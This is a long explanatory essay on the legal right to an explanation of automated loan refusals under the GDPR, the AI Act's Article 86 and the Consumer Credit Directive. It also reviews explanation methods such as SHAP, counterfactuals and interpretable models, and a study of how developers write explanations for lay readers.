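Under the court's ruling, trade secrets can still limit the explanation a person gets. Under the GDPR, access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, but protecting those rights should not lead to a refusal of all information. A company that claims secrecy must therefore give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides whether the person gets all of it, part of it or none. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert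 wanted.

For the applicant, this improves on SCHUFA's refusal, because the bank can no longer settle the question by itself. However, she may never see the evidence that would show whether the explanation is accurate. She has to trust an official or a judge to check it, and they may need an expert, as the Vienna court did. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to the explanation the judges had in mind than to the one the expert proposed, because a bank reveals little of its formula by telling one person that a higher balance would have changed the result.

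### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The AI Act's right to explanation covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. The text of *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk was current as of 27 July 2026, and the July amendment did not change the article.

"Any affected person subject to a decision" may ask for an explanation, even if she is not a customer of whoever made the decision. The words "subject to a decision" probably exclude people who suffer only indirectly, such as the family of someone refused a loan.

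The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring and hiring. Systems used in critical infrastructure are excluded. The main advance on the GDPR is that the word "solely" is missing, so a decision "on the basis of the output" can include one that a loan officer made after looking at the score.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the test depends partly on her own view, she can ask whether the bank discriminated without first proving that it did. A court would still have to decide whether the effect was significant.

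The deployer, which in the loan case is the bank, owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. One is the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure, for instance whether the officer could depart from the score and did. The other is "the main elements of the decision taken", which could mean the reasons that decided her case or only the kinds of factor that the bank considers. The first meaning fits the purpose better, since "the decision taken" is a particular decision, and an applicant could do little with a list of factors that applies to everyone.

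*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, also insists on a demanding reading of Article 86, under which people can challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 gives no right to human review or to contest the decision, so someone who finds a mistake in the explanation has to rely on another law to get the decision changed.

The AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the explanation, which may also reopen the gap that the SCHUFA ruling closed. When a separate agency runs the system and sends the bank only a score, the bank can say that it does not use the system, and the agency can say that it does not make the decision. A court could extend the SCHUFA reasoning to the AI Act and treat the score as the agency's decision, but the Act's definitions leave this uncertain.

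EU or national law can create exceptions to the right in Article 86, and the right applies only to the extent that it is "not otherwise provided for under Union law".

### In force, but hard to use

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to December 2027, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, under which the Act applies from that date except for the parts listed separately, and Chapter IX is not one of them.

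In practice, hardly anyone can rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, exempts operators of older systems, including deployers, from "this Regulation" as a whole and not just from the high-risk requirements. It therefore seems to exempt banks from Article 86 for every credit-scoring system they use today. The rules that classify a system as high-risk also do not apply yet.

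The exemption refers to "this Regulation", which is hard to read as "this Regulation except Article 86". An applicant could fairly argue that the exemption exists to spare companies from redesigning old products, and that explaining a decision requires no redesign. But if courts follow the wording, banks will owe explanations under Article 86 only for systems they introduce or substantially change after the deadline.

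### Does Article 86 reach credit scoring?

Even after 2027, lawyers will disagree about whether a refused borrower can use Article 86. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that she can't, because she already has a right to an explanation under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. The directive was adopted in 2023, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. It must include the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also express her view and ask for a review. Górski notes that this right is easier to trigger than the GDPR's, since automated processing only has to be "involved".

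Others assume that Article 86 still has a role. Günther and colleagues write that a loan applicant has the Article 86 right "under certain circumstances". *Déjà vu?* (2025), an article comparing the GDPR with the AI Act, concludes that Article 86 gives people complementary protection. The article does not cover the credit directive, but its conclusion supports the view that another EU right to information does not automatically replace Article 86. The phrase "only to the extent" also suggests that Article 86 fills whatever gap the other law leaves.

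| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Automated processing in a consumer's credit assessment | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Explanation | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision |
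| Who answers | Controller, which can be a scoring agency | Lender | Deployer |
| Human review | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes | No separate right |

For an ordinary consumer loan, the gap is small because the credit directive already requires the lender to explain how the automated processing affected the decision, which covers most of what Article 86 means by the system's role. Górski is therefore right about the typical case, but his conclusion does not hold for all credit scoring. The directive does not cover mortgages, most loans above €100,000 or loans for business purposes. For example, a self-employed plumber borrowing to buy a work van is a natural person whose creditworthiness the bank may assess with a high-risk system, but she is not borrowing as a consumer. If a loan officer had a real say in the refusal, the GDPR may not help her either, and Article 86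 could be her only right to an explanation.

Another gap arises when a country is late in putting the credit rules into national law, because a directive binds member states and people generally cannot invoke it directly against a private bank. A borrower in that country could argue that EU law does not yet provide the right to an explanation and that Article 86 therefore applies. The bank would answer that the directive already provides the right and that the country is at fault for not implementing it.

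The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, gives a similar right to platform workers, who do delivery or transport work through apps. They can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took "or supported". The platform must give written reasons for certain decisions, such as suspending an account, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Since these workers can already demand an explanation when a human made the final decision, they will rarely need Article 86.

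### The refused loan under these rules

Suppose the applicant wanted a consumer loan, and her country has implemented the credit directive. The bank's file still shows $4,000 instead of $14,000.

A loan applicant assessed on a wrong account balance can find the error without any explanation of the model. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her data, and the CJEU treats checking the data's accuracy as part of this right of access, separate from the right to information about the logic behind the decision. She can then demand a correction under Article 16. The credit directive also requires lenders to base their assessments on accurate information.

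The copy of her data would not show her that the balance mattered. She needs the explanation for that, and the credit directive entitles her to it whether the officer made the decision or only passed on the score. If the bank writes that a balance of $14,000 would have changed the result, she will realise that she already has that much and can ask for a review with the right figure. This is contestation in the full sense because the bank must reconsider the decision, although it does not have to grant the loan.

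Her question about age is harder to answer. If age was part of the logic, the bank must tell her whether hers counted against her. But the law does not entitle her to other applicants' data, so she depends on an authority or a court to find out whether the model treats older people unfairly.

### Open cases and proposed changes

The first questions about Article 86 reached the CJEU before the article applied. In late 2024 a court in Sofia referred *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a dispute over charges that a telecoms company had calculated automatically. The court asked, among other things, what the company must disclose about its system so that somebody can check the charges. The case is poorly suited to settling what Article 86 means, because the dispute predates August 2026 and Annex III does not list phone billing.

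In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a wider package on digital law. The European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them in the summer of 2026, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The proposal would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for banks to automate refusals. Applicants would keep the right to information about the decision's logic and the right to contest the decision.

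Another part of the proposal could do more damage to explanations. It would let controllers refuse an access request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A bank might use this against an applicant who wants the information for a discrimination claim. She could answer that the CJEU sees contesting a decision as the main purpose of this right, so using it for that is not abuse.

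### Enforcing the right

An applicant starts by writing to the bank, which normally has a month to answer a request under the GDPR. If the answer is poor, she can complain to the data protection authority for free or sue the bank. The authority can demand all the information it needs, and its staff are bound to secrecy, which weakens a bank's reasons for hiding its formula from them. She can also challenge the authority's decision in court. The CJEU held that courts can review the whole decision, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that they may only check whether the authority handled the complaint properly. If a breach of the GDPR has harmed her, she can claim compensation.

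The two leading cases show how slow this can be. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The Austrian phone customer won in October 2019 but waited more than five years to learn what her victory entitled her to, and the Vienna court still had to apply the answer. Few people would persist for so long over a contract for €10 a month. Their persistence mattered more to others than to the women themselves, because the CJEU's interpretation binds courts across the EU.

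National courts have rarely required companies to show exactly how they reached a result, Górski reports, drawing on *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025). That study examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU, which raised questions about the right's scope and content and about how to balance it against other interests. An appeal court in Amsterdam considered it enough to disclose the weights a system uses across all cases, and Austria's federal administrative court took a similar view. These rulings came before the 2025 judgment and are hard to reconcile with it, since a person who knows only the general weights may not learn why she was refused. They still show what companies are likely to offer if nobody demands more.

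Enforcement of Article 86 is less developed. People can complain to the market surveillance authority, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in the summer of 2026 that several countries had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. Only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their single point of contact. Article 86 is also missing from the Act's list of breaches with fixed maximum fines, so the penalty depends on national law. A bank that buys its scoring system from another company normally answers to a national authority, not the AI Office. An applicant has better prospects with a GDPR complaint until the national authorities are working.

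## How can a decision be explained so that the person affected can use the explanation?

European law entitles the applicant to an explanation but leaves the bank a lot of freedom over its form. Which form is useful to her depends on what she wants to do next. She may want to qualify for a loan later, which researchers call recourse, or she may want the bank to overturn this refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that an applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the bank judged her correctly and tries to become a better risk, while one who contests the refusal thinks the bank misjudged her.

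Lenders have three main ways to explain a refusal:

| Form | What the bank needs | What it calculates | What the applicant might read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | Her points on each factor, and other people's | The factors on which she falls furthest short | "Account balance" |
| Feature attribution | The model, her data and other people's data | Each input's share of the gap between her score and the average | "Your balance lowered your score by 0.20" |
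| Counterfactual explanation | The model, her data and a measure of distance | The nearest set of figures with the other result | "With a balance of $14,000, you would have received the loan" |

### Naming the main reasons

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the process. The lender sends a notice with, in practice, no more than four specific reasons, such as "unable to verify income". Official guidance from 1985 suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. For example, if people who only just pass typically get 35 points for their balance, and the applicant gets 10 but is close to average on the other factors, her balance is the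 principal reason.

She learns from this where she is weakest compared with other people, but not how close she came to approval or what would have changed the result. The lender doesn't have to say whether a factor was too high or too low. It may write "length of residence" and leave her to guess that she hasn't lived at her address long enough.

One advantage of principal reasons is that they can include things an applicant cannot change. The US law behind these notices is an anti-discrimination law, and an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what counted against her even if she can do nothing about it.

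### Dividing up the score

The 1985 method presupposes a model that awards points for each factor, which a neural network does not do. Lenders with complex models therefore often calculate a substitute. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which has become one of the most popular methods of feature attribution. It divides the gap between a person's score and the average score among the inputs, so that

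*her score = average score + the sum of the contributions of her inputs.*

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and balance, the average score is 0.70, and the bank refuses anyone below 0.60. To find the contributions, a program sets one or both inputs to the applicant's values in many other people's records, runs the model on them and averages the scores:

| Inputs set to her values | Average score |
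|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Balance only | 0.48 |
| Income only | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.56 |

If the program sets the balance first, the average changes by −0.22. If it sets the income first, adding the balance lowers the average from 0.74 to 0.56, a change of −0.18. SHAP takes the mean of the two changes, so her balance contributes −0.20. The same calculation gives +0.06 for her income, and 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.56, which is her score. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the contributions.

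The −0.20 compares her with the average person in the data. It does not predict how much she would gain by saving more, though she could easily read it that way. The two amounts agree only for additive models, which add up a separate term for each input.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an example of how an explanation can mislead the person affected. A lender knows only whether people are at least 60 years old and whether they have savings of at least 60,000. The most accurate model for its data approves younger people with savings and refuses everyone else, so it approves 40 of 160 people, an average of 0.25. For a 62-year-old without savings, SHAP assigns −0.125 to age and −0.125 to savings. A letter based on these values would present savings as half the reason for the refusal, but no amount of saving would get this person a loan.

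Cheon and colleagues call this problem "reasons without recourse" and measured how common it is. They trained models on three public credit datasets, listed the four highest-scoring inputs for each refused person, and checked whether changing any one of them alone could lead to approval. For a simple model trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77 percent of the SHAP lists contained no input that could do so. With LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one case, the figure was 93 percent.

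These figures make the methods look worse than they are. Of the people this model refused, 22 percent could not have won approval through any change the researchers considered possible, and another 37 percent would have had to change at least two inputs. Even a perfect list could therefore have helped only the remaining 41 percent, who needed to change just one. SHAP gave a useful input to 23 percent of everyone refused, a little over half of those it could have helped.

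As a remedy, Cheon and colleagues calculate what share of the possible changes to each input would lead to approval, and list only the inputs for which that share is above zero. For people whom no change would help, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. This protects people from false hope but leaves those with the most reason to object without an explanation. It would be better to tell them that nothing they can do would change the result.

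### Finding the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation directly answers the question of what to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people about the closest possible world in which they would have received a different score. To find it, the program looks for the smallest set of changes to the applicant's figures that would change the model's decision. In the loan case, the change is an extra $10,000 in her account.

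A bank can give a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change, by running the model repeatedly, without understanding or disclosing how it works. Such an explanation is also easy to grasp. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites psychological research that finds children develop counterfactual reasoning about the past between five and twelve years old.

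Which change counts as "closest" depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose the model would also have approved the applicant if she earned $62,000 instead of $50,000. To compare $12,000 of income with $10,000 of savings, the program usually divides each amount by how much income or savings varies among the people in the data. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and savings by $8,000, the distances are 0.6 for income and 1.25 for savings, so the bank advises her to earn more. If incomes vary by $10,000 and savings by $20,000, the distances are 1.2 and 0.5, so it advises her to save more. The advice changes even though her situation is the same, and neither scale reflects which change would be easier for her.

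Another of the four hidden assumptions that Barocas and colleagues identify is that a change in a figure corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to increase his income but doesn't mention that his length of employment also matters. He might find a better-paid job, but if the model gives higher scores to people who stay with one employer, changing jobs could hurt his application more than the extra income helps it.

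The third assumption is that the loan is separate from the rest of a person's life. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance would be foolish to stay in the old one just to improve their chances with a credit model.

The last assumption is that the model does not change, that moving further in the recommended direction always helps, and that there are only two possible outcomes. But lenders retrain their models and charge different interest rates. A borrower may follow the advice and discover that it only qualified her for an expensive loan. The lender chooses which rate to explain, and can make that choice in its own interest.

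Counterfactuals can also hide the most important factor in a decision, because they focus on what is easiest to change and tend to leave out what people cannot change. If the model penalised the applicant for her age, the bank could still truthfully tell her that a higher balance would have been enough, and she would conclude that the outcome had been under her control.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend giving people several different counterfactuals in many situations, so they can choose one that suits them, which also helps with the problem of distance. But Barocas and colleagues warn that each additional counterfactual reveals more of the model, so banks that want to keep it secret will offer few.

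### What the applicant will assume

The bank tells her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She expects her income to rise to $55,000, which would let her save $5,000 a year, so she plans to apply again when she is 34. Günther and colleagues set out what she is likely to take for granted:

- **More savings would also be enough.** If she ends up with $16,000, she expects the bank to approve her all the more readily.
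- **The advice will survive two more birthdays.** She also expects it to survive her pay rise.
- **Similar people get similar advice.** Someone in their early thirties with about the same income and savings would also get the loan after saving another $10,000.

All three can be false even if the bank's statement is true. Many lenders could use a random forest, a common type of model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of tests, such as whether their balance is above $13,500. Together, the trees can produce a jagged boundary between approval and refusal. The model might approve her at $14,000 but refuse her at $16,000, because the few past borrowers with balances near $16,000 happened to default. It might require a balance of $20,000 for anyone aged 34 or over. It might also refuse a 33-year-old colleague who earns $51,000 and raises his balance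 from $4,500 to $14,500.

Cheon and colleagues found such behaviour in a model they had trained on public credit data. One person was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved them if they had reduced this to 66 percent, but not to 55 percent. Another person had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change in income that would have got them a loan was a fall of at least 581. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward lower incomes. This was a research model, and a careful bank would have tested for the problem, but an applicant cannot tell whether her bank has done so.

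### Why the explanation alone is not enough

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, for complex models, an applicant refused by a bank could not work out from the letter whether her assumptions hold. They start with all the models that the bank might be using, given what she knows. The refusal rules out every model that would have approved her, and the explanation then rules out those that do not fit it. The paper calls an explanation informative if it tells her something new about how the model treats other cases. More precisely, for a random sample of cases, there must be some chance that the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the models left after the refusal.

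Ordinary counterfactuals fail this test if the model could be a decision tree of any depth or any continuous function. The applicant learns that the model approves one exact combination of figures, but it could approve or reject any other combination. No number of further explanations helps. SHAP values also fail for trees of any depth.

The same explanations become informative if she knows the model is simple. A decision tree with at most three questions per person can sort people into at most eight groups. Once she knows that one group contains an approved case, at most seven groups remain for everyone else, which limits what the model can do.

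Counterfactuals that are guaranteed to be the nearest are an exception. They are informative even for complex models, because they imply that every smaller change would still lead to a refusal. But the applicant learns from this which changes would fail, when she wants to know which would succeed. Programs that generate counterfactuals also usually search by trial and error, so they cannot guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

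This test is strict because an explanation passes only if it rules something out with certainty. In practice, the applicant might reasonably guess that a model that approves her at $14,000 would also approve her at $14,500, and she would often be right. The proof shows that she needs to know something about the model that the explanation does not contain. It doesn't show that most explanations mislead people.

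### Explanation cards

The provider can supply this missing information on an explanation card, as Günther and colleagues (2026) propose. The card for counterfactuals covers three properties that match her assumptions.

The suggested figures are *stable* if the model approves everyone whose figures fall within some range around them. In symbols, *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* for every *x* between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, where *f* is the score and *t* the threshold. The advice is *stable around the input* if the model refuses everyone within some range around the applicant's present figures but would approve all of them if they made the same change. The approved range is *monotonic* in an input, such as the balance, if anyone within it can increase that input by any amount without losing approval.

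Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it has at least one of the two kinds of stability. Monotonicity at the suggested figures alone isn't enough. If she knows that the model approves 32-year-olds who earn exactly $50,000 and have at least $14,000, she still doesn't know whether it approves people who earn $50,001. That knowledge could still be useful to her if she could find the money before her age or income changed. An informative counterfactual can also be useless in practice because its range is tiny, so the card states how large the range is.

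Their example is a decision tree trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutsche Mark. The bank refuses an applicant who has no savings and advises them to open a savings account with 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount also works, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Few people would guess that opening one could lead the bank to refuse the loan. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also shows that the bank refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason and gives them the same advice.

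With a decision tree, the provider can read these limits from the questions that lead to the approval. Inputs that do not appear in those questions do not affect it. In our loan case, the provider might write on the card that any balance above $14,000 is enough while the applicant is under 36 and earns at least $48,000. If the age limit were 34, she would know that her plan would fail and that she had to save faster.

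The card shifts the work of interpretation from the applicant to the provider, so the applicant no longer has to know what a counterfactual leaves open. Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether this works in practice.

They also designed a card for doctors who see SHAP values. It shows how a patient's age affects the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, with a band that marks how much the prediction itself changes. If the band is wide, the doctor should not use the plot to predict what a change in age would do. Günther and colleagues concede that this card is more technical, and a loan applicant would probably get little from it.

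Even a card that people understand can become outdated. The provider tests the bank's current model, but the bank may have retrained that model by the time the applicant reapplies in two years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a bank would have to approve someone who follows its advice even if the model has since changed. A bank could reasonably object to an open-ended promise, since interest rates and the economy also change, but it could put an expiry date on the advice.

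The loan card also comes from a single decision tree, whose limits are easy to extract. For a random forest or a neural network, the provider would need another way to find the limits, and there may be no useful range to report. Cards are therefore easiest to make for fairly simple models.

### Using a readable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining models that nobody can read.

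Her main argument concerns faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Many methods explain a complex model by building a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, the organisation could use it and discard the original. If it matches the original 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the reader cannot tell which. Even a close imitation may reach the same results from different inputs. For instance, it might use race to predict whether someone will be arrested, when the original used only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

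This argument is strong against methods like LIME but weaker against counterfactuals, because a bank that runs its actual model with a balance of $14,000 learns for certain what the model does in that case. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on the grounds that the bank should suggest the change the applicant herself would find easiest, and it usually doesn't know which change that is. The applicant may not know either until she tries to save the money.

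Rudin disputes the usual defence of complex models, that they are more accurate. She calls it a myth that they must be, particularly for data like a bank's, with well-defined inputs such as income and debt. In 2018 FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well, and one of them won a prize from the company. She suggests a general reason, which is that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models of about equal accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is interpretable.

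Mistakes like the missing digit are also less likely with simple models. Rudin discusses COMPAS, which US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1 percent of them wrong, about 73 percent of files will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 percent for a model with three inputs.

A model can be large and still readable. Rudin describes one with hundreds of rules, each sufficient to refuse a loan, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of late accounts. The bank can explain a refusal by showing the applicant just one rule that applies to her. That rule is a complete and faithful reason, but it may be poor advice. If a second rule also applies, fixing the first problem will not get her the loan, so the bank should show her every rule that applies.

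Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Her critics dispute different points. On accuracy, *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) notes that there is a trade-off with interpretability only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Somebody has to check this for each task, and the results vary. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but by a limited margin. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious.

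Another reply is that readable models may not help the people who need the explanations. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites a study in two areas of public policy that found interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes. It also notes that organisations cannot make an existing black box readable, so those that keep one have to rely on post-hoc explanations.

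The second reply is right that the applicant still needs someone to turn the model into a letter she can follow, but that is no reason for the bank to prefer the black box. With a readable model, whoever writes the letter can check every sentence against the model. Credit scoring is also the kind of task for which Rudin's evidence is strongest. A bank that buys or builds a new system should therefore at least have to show what it would lose by using a readable one.

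### Explanations for people who want to object

The advice so far has assumed that the refusal was correct. An applicant who wants to overturn it needs different information, and explanations of the model provide little of it. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her score, which seems odd enough that she may suspect a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such clashes with common sense reveal only that the model is wrong about somebody with similar figures, not necessarily about her.

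They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank to change its decision by its own standards:

- **Wrong data.** The bank used a false figure, and the correct one would have led to approval.
- **Neglected evidence.** The applicant has, for example, substantial savings at another bank, which the model did not consider.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models that are just as accurate and just as well supported would have approved her.

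Rudin describes how many equally good models can exist for the same data. If those models disagree about a loan applicant, her refusal depends on which one the bank happened to pick. This gives her a ground for contesting the decision, but she can't discover the disagreement herself, because she would need the bank's data to train the other models. The bank could also reply that every lender has borderline cases and has to draw the line somewhere. Wrong data and neglected evidence are more practical grounds, since she knows her own finances better than the bank does.

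She can use that knowledge only if she sees the data the bank used. A counterfactual would reveal the missing digit because it happens to mention the balance. If the mistake were in her income, the same letter would not help her find it. Partly for this reason, Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect data errors. They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The applicant could enter her finances with a different age and, if the result changes, report that to a regulator.

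Even perfect understanding of the model would not be enough for a successful objection. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who reads that she has an "insufficient credit history" but cannot check whether this is true or compare her treatment with that of similar people. She needs access to evidence, somebody who can rule on her complaint, clear standards for the ruling and a remedy if she wins. The bank's letter cannot provide all of this, but it can state who made the decision, what data they used and where she can object.

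For the loan case, such a letter might read:

> We have refused your loan. Our scoring system gave you a score below our limit. A loan officer, Ms Berg, reviewed the result and decided to follow it. We used these details: age 32, yearly income $50,000, account balance $4,000. If you send us proof that any of them is wrong, we will assess you again. Your balance lowered your score the most, and your age lowered it slightly. With a balance of $14,000 or more, you would have received the loan. This advice is valid until the end of next year, as long as you are under 36 and earn at least $48,000. If you think we have overlooked something, you can ask a different officer to review the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority. We enclose both addresses.

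Only the third paragraph requires the bank to analyse its model. For the others, it needs accurate records and staff with the time and authority to reconsider a refusal.

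## Do developers write explanations that users understand?

Many companies leave texts such as refusal letters to the engineers and data scientists who build the system, few of whom have learned to write for laypeople. Policies that demand explanations mostly assume that developers can write clear ones once a rule requires it. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this assumption in two experiments with 194 graduate students.

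### The eye-screening experiments

The students were taking a course on building software with machine learning. Of those enrolled, 63 percent had experience as data scientists from a job, an internship or research, and 51 percent had similar experience as software engineers. Only 29 percent had worked in industry.

The students wrote explanations for an invented low-cost device that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A nurse or volunteer photographs the patient's eye, and a model grades the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Each student received a working model and wrote one explanation of the system as a whole and others of individual diagnoses. They first had four hours of lectures and lab work on explanation, mostly about tools such as LIME and Anchors, which marks the parts of an image that determine the model's prediction, and then spent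 about eight hours on the task.

In the first experiment, 124 students each worked under one of six versions of a policy. The short version was a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that asks for plain-language documentation and for clear, timely and accessible explanations. The long version added specific requirements, such as stating the system's limitations and writing for untrained users at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). Each length came with one of two stated purposes (effective collaboration between humans and AI, or the dignity of individuals) or with none. Students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

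In the second experiment, 70 students from another semester all received the long list, and graders marked them on compliance. This time the researchers also specified the readers, who were nurses and volunteers for the general explanation and patients for the individual one.

*The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025) reports that the wording of the policy made little difference in its first experiment. Students reported the model's accuracy whether or not their version asked for it, and they rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, though every version required it. The stated purpose had no visible effect. Many students also claimed to comply when they plainly did not.

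Enforcement raised compliance with almost every requirement, but compliance with some remained low. Even with grades at stake, only 47 percent of students gave a way to report misuse or harm, and 20 percent stated which personal data the device had used. Across both experiments, only four explanations were simple enough for an eighth-grade reading level, and no student met that standard in both texts. One student objected that engineers should spend their time on systems and that nobody normally expects perfect English from software experts.

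Nahar and colleagues also judged whether the intended readers could use the explanations, regardless of compliance. They found four common faults:

| Fault | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not make sense of it, or it was technically wrong | 7 percent of individual and 12 percent of general explanations | Unlabelled output from an explanation tool |
| The reader needs to know machine learning | 88 percent of all solutions | "Confusion matrix" |
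| The patient needs medical knowledge | 22 percent of individual explanations | "Microaneurysms", with no definition |
| It ignores how people will use the device | 66 percent of all solutions | Accuracy by patient group, with no advice on when nurses should take extra care |

In one of the worst cases, a student used SHAP to calculate how much each pixel of an eye image contributed to the result, then printed the numbers for the top row of pixels. A patient could not tell from these numbers which part of the eye mattered or whether to see a doctor.

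One of the better explanations listed the patient's details and diagnosis and continued: "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." It then explained that abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina and can lead to blindness, and urged the patient to see an eye specialist.

This text barely explains the model. It tells the patient what the result means and what to do, which is close to what Broniatowski calls interpretation. The clinicians the researchers consulted wanted little more than that, and preferred a handout with the result, the personal data used, the next steps and a contact for anyone who doubts the result. Someone refused a loan needs more explanation, because she may want to dispute the bank's reasons.

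The good example also shows that the reading-level test is harsh. The researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which measures only sentence and word length, so any text that names the disease scores as harder to read. The good summary scores at around eleventh grade. The finding that 88 percent of solutions required expertise in machine learning is therefore more informative than the four passes on the reading-level test.

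Enforcement significantly reduced only one fault, the neglect of how people will use the device. In the second experiment, 24 percent of the general explanations had this fault, compared with 79 percent of the individual ones. Having to write about limitations and misuse probably made students think about the nurse's work. But unlike the students in the first experiment, they also knew who their readers were, so grading may not be the only cause of the reduction.

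The main weakness of the study is that no patient or nurse read the explanations. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 40, which shows that they applied the same criteria, but patients might have judged differently. The researchers admit that they may be stricter than ordinary users. The students also had no training in medical communication and little chance to ask a clinician, whereas a medical device company would employ people who know the field. But the students had just studied explanation, which many working developers have not. The experiments are good evidence that a rule and some technical training are not enough, though the 88 percent is not an estimate for commercial products.

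### Explanations for the people who make them

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. They took the idea from *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, in which the software designer Alan Cooper blames bad software on programmers who design for people like themselves. Miller and colleagues found that only one of 17 relevant papers on a workshop's reading list based its method on research into how people explain things to each other.

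According to that research, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and they expect one or two causes. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her. If she gets a chart of how much each input contributed, she has to work that out herself.

Their reading list was short and meant only as an illustration, but larger counts give similar results. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7 percent, included a study with people. They looked for such studies only among the 253 papers that contained certain terms, so they probably missed some. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning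 conferences and found user studies in 11 percent. Even if the higher figure is right, developers usually choose a method that nobody has shown to help laypeople.

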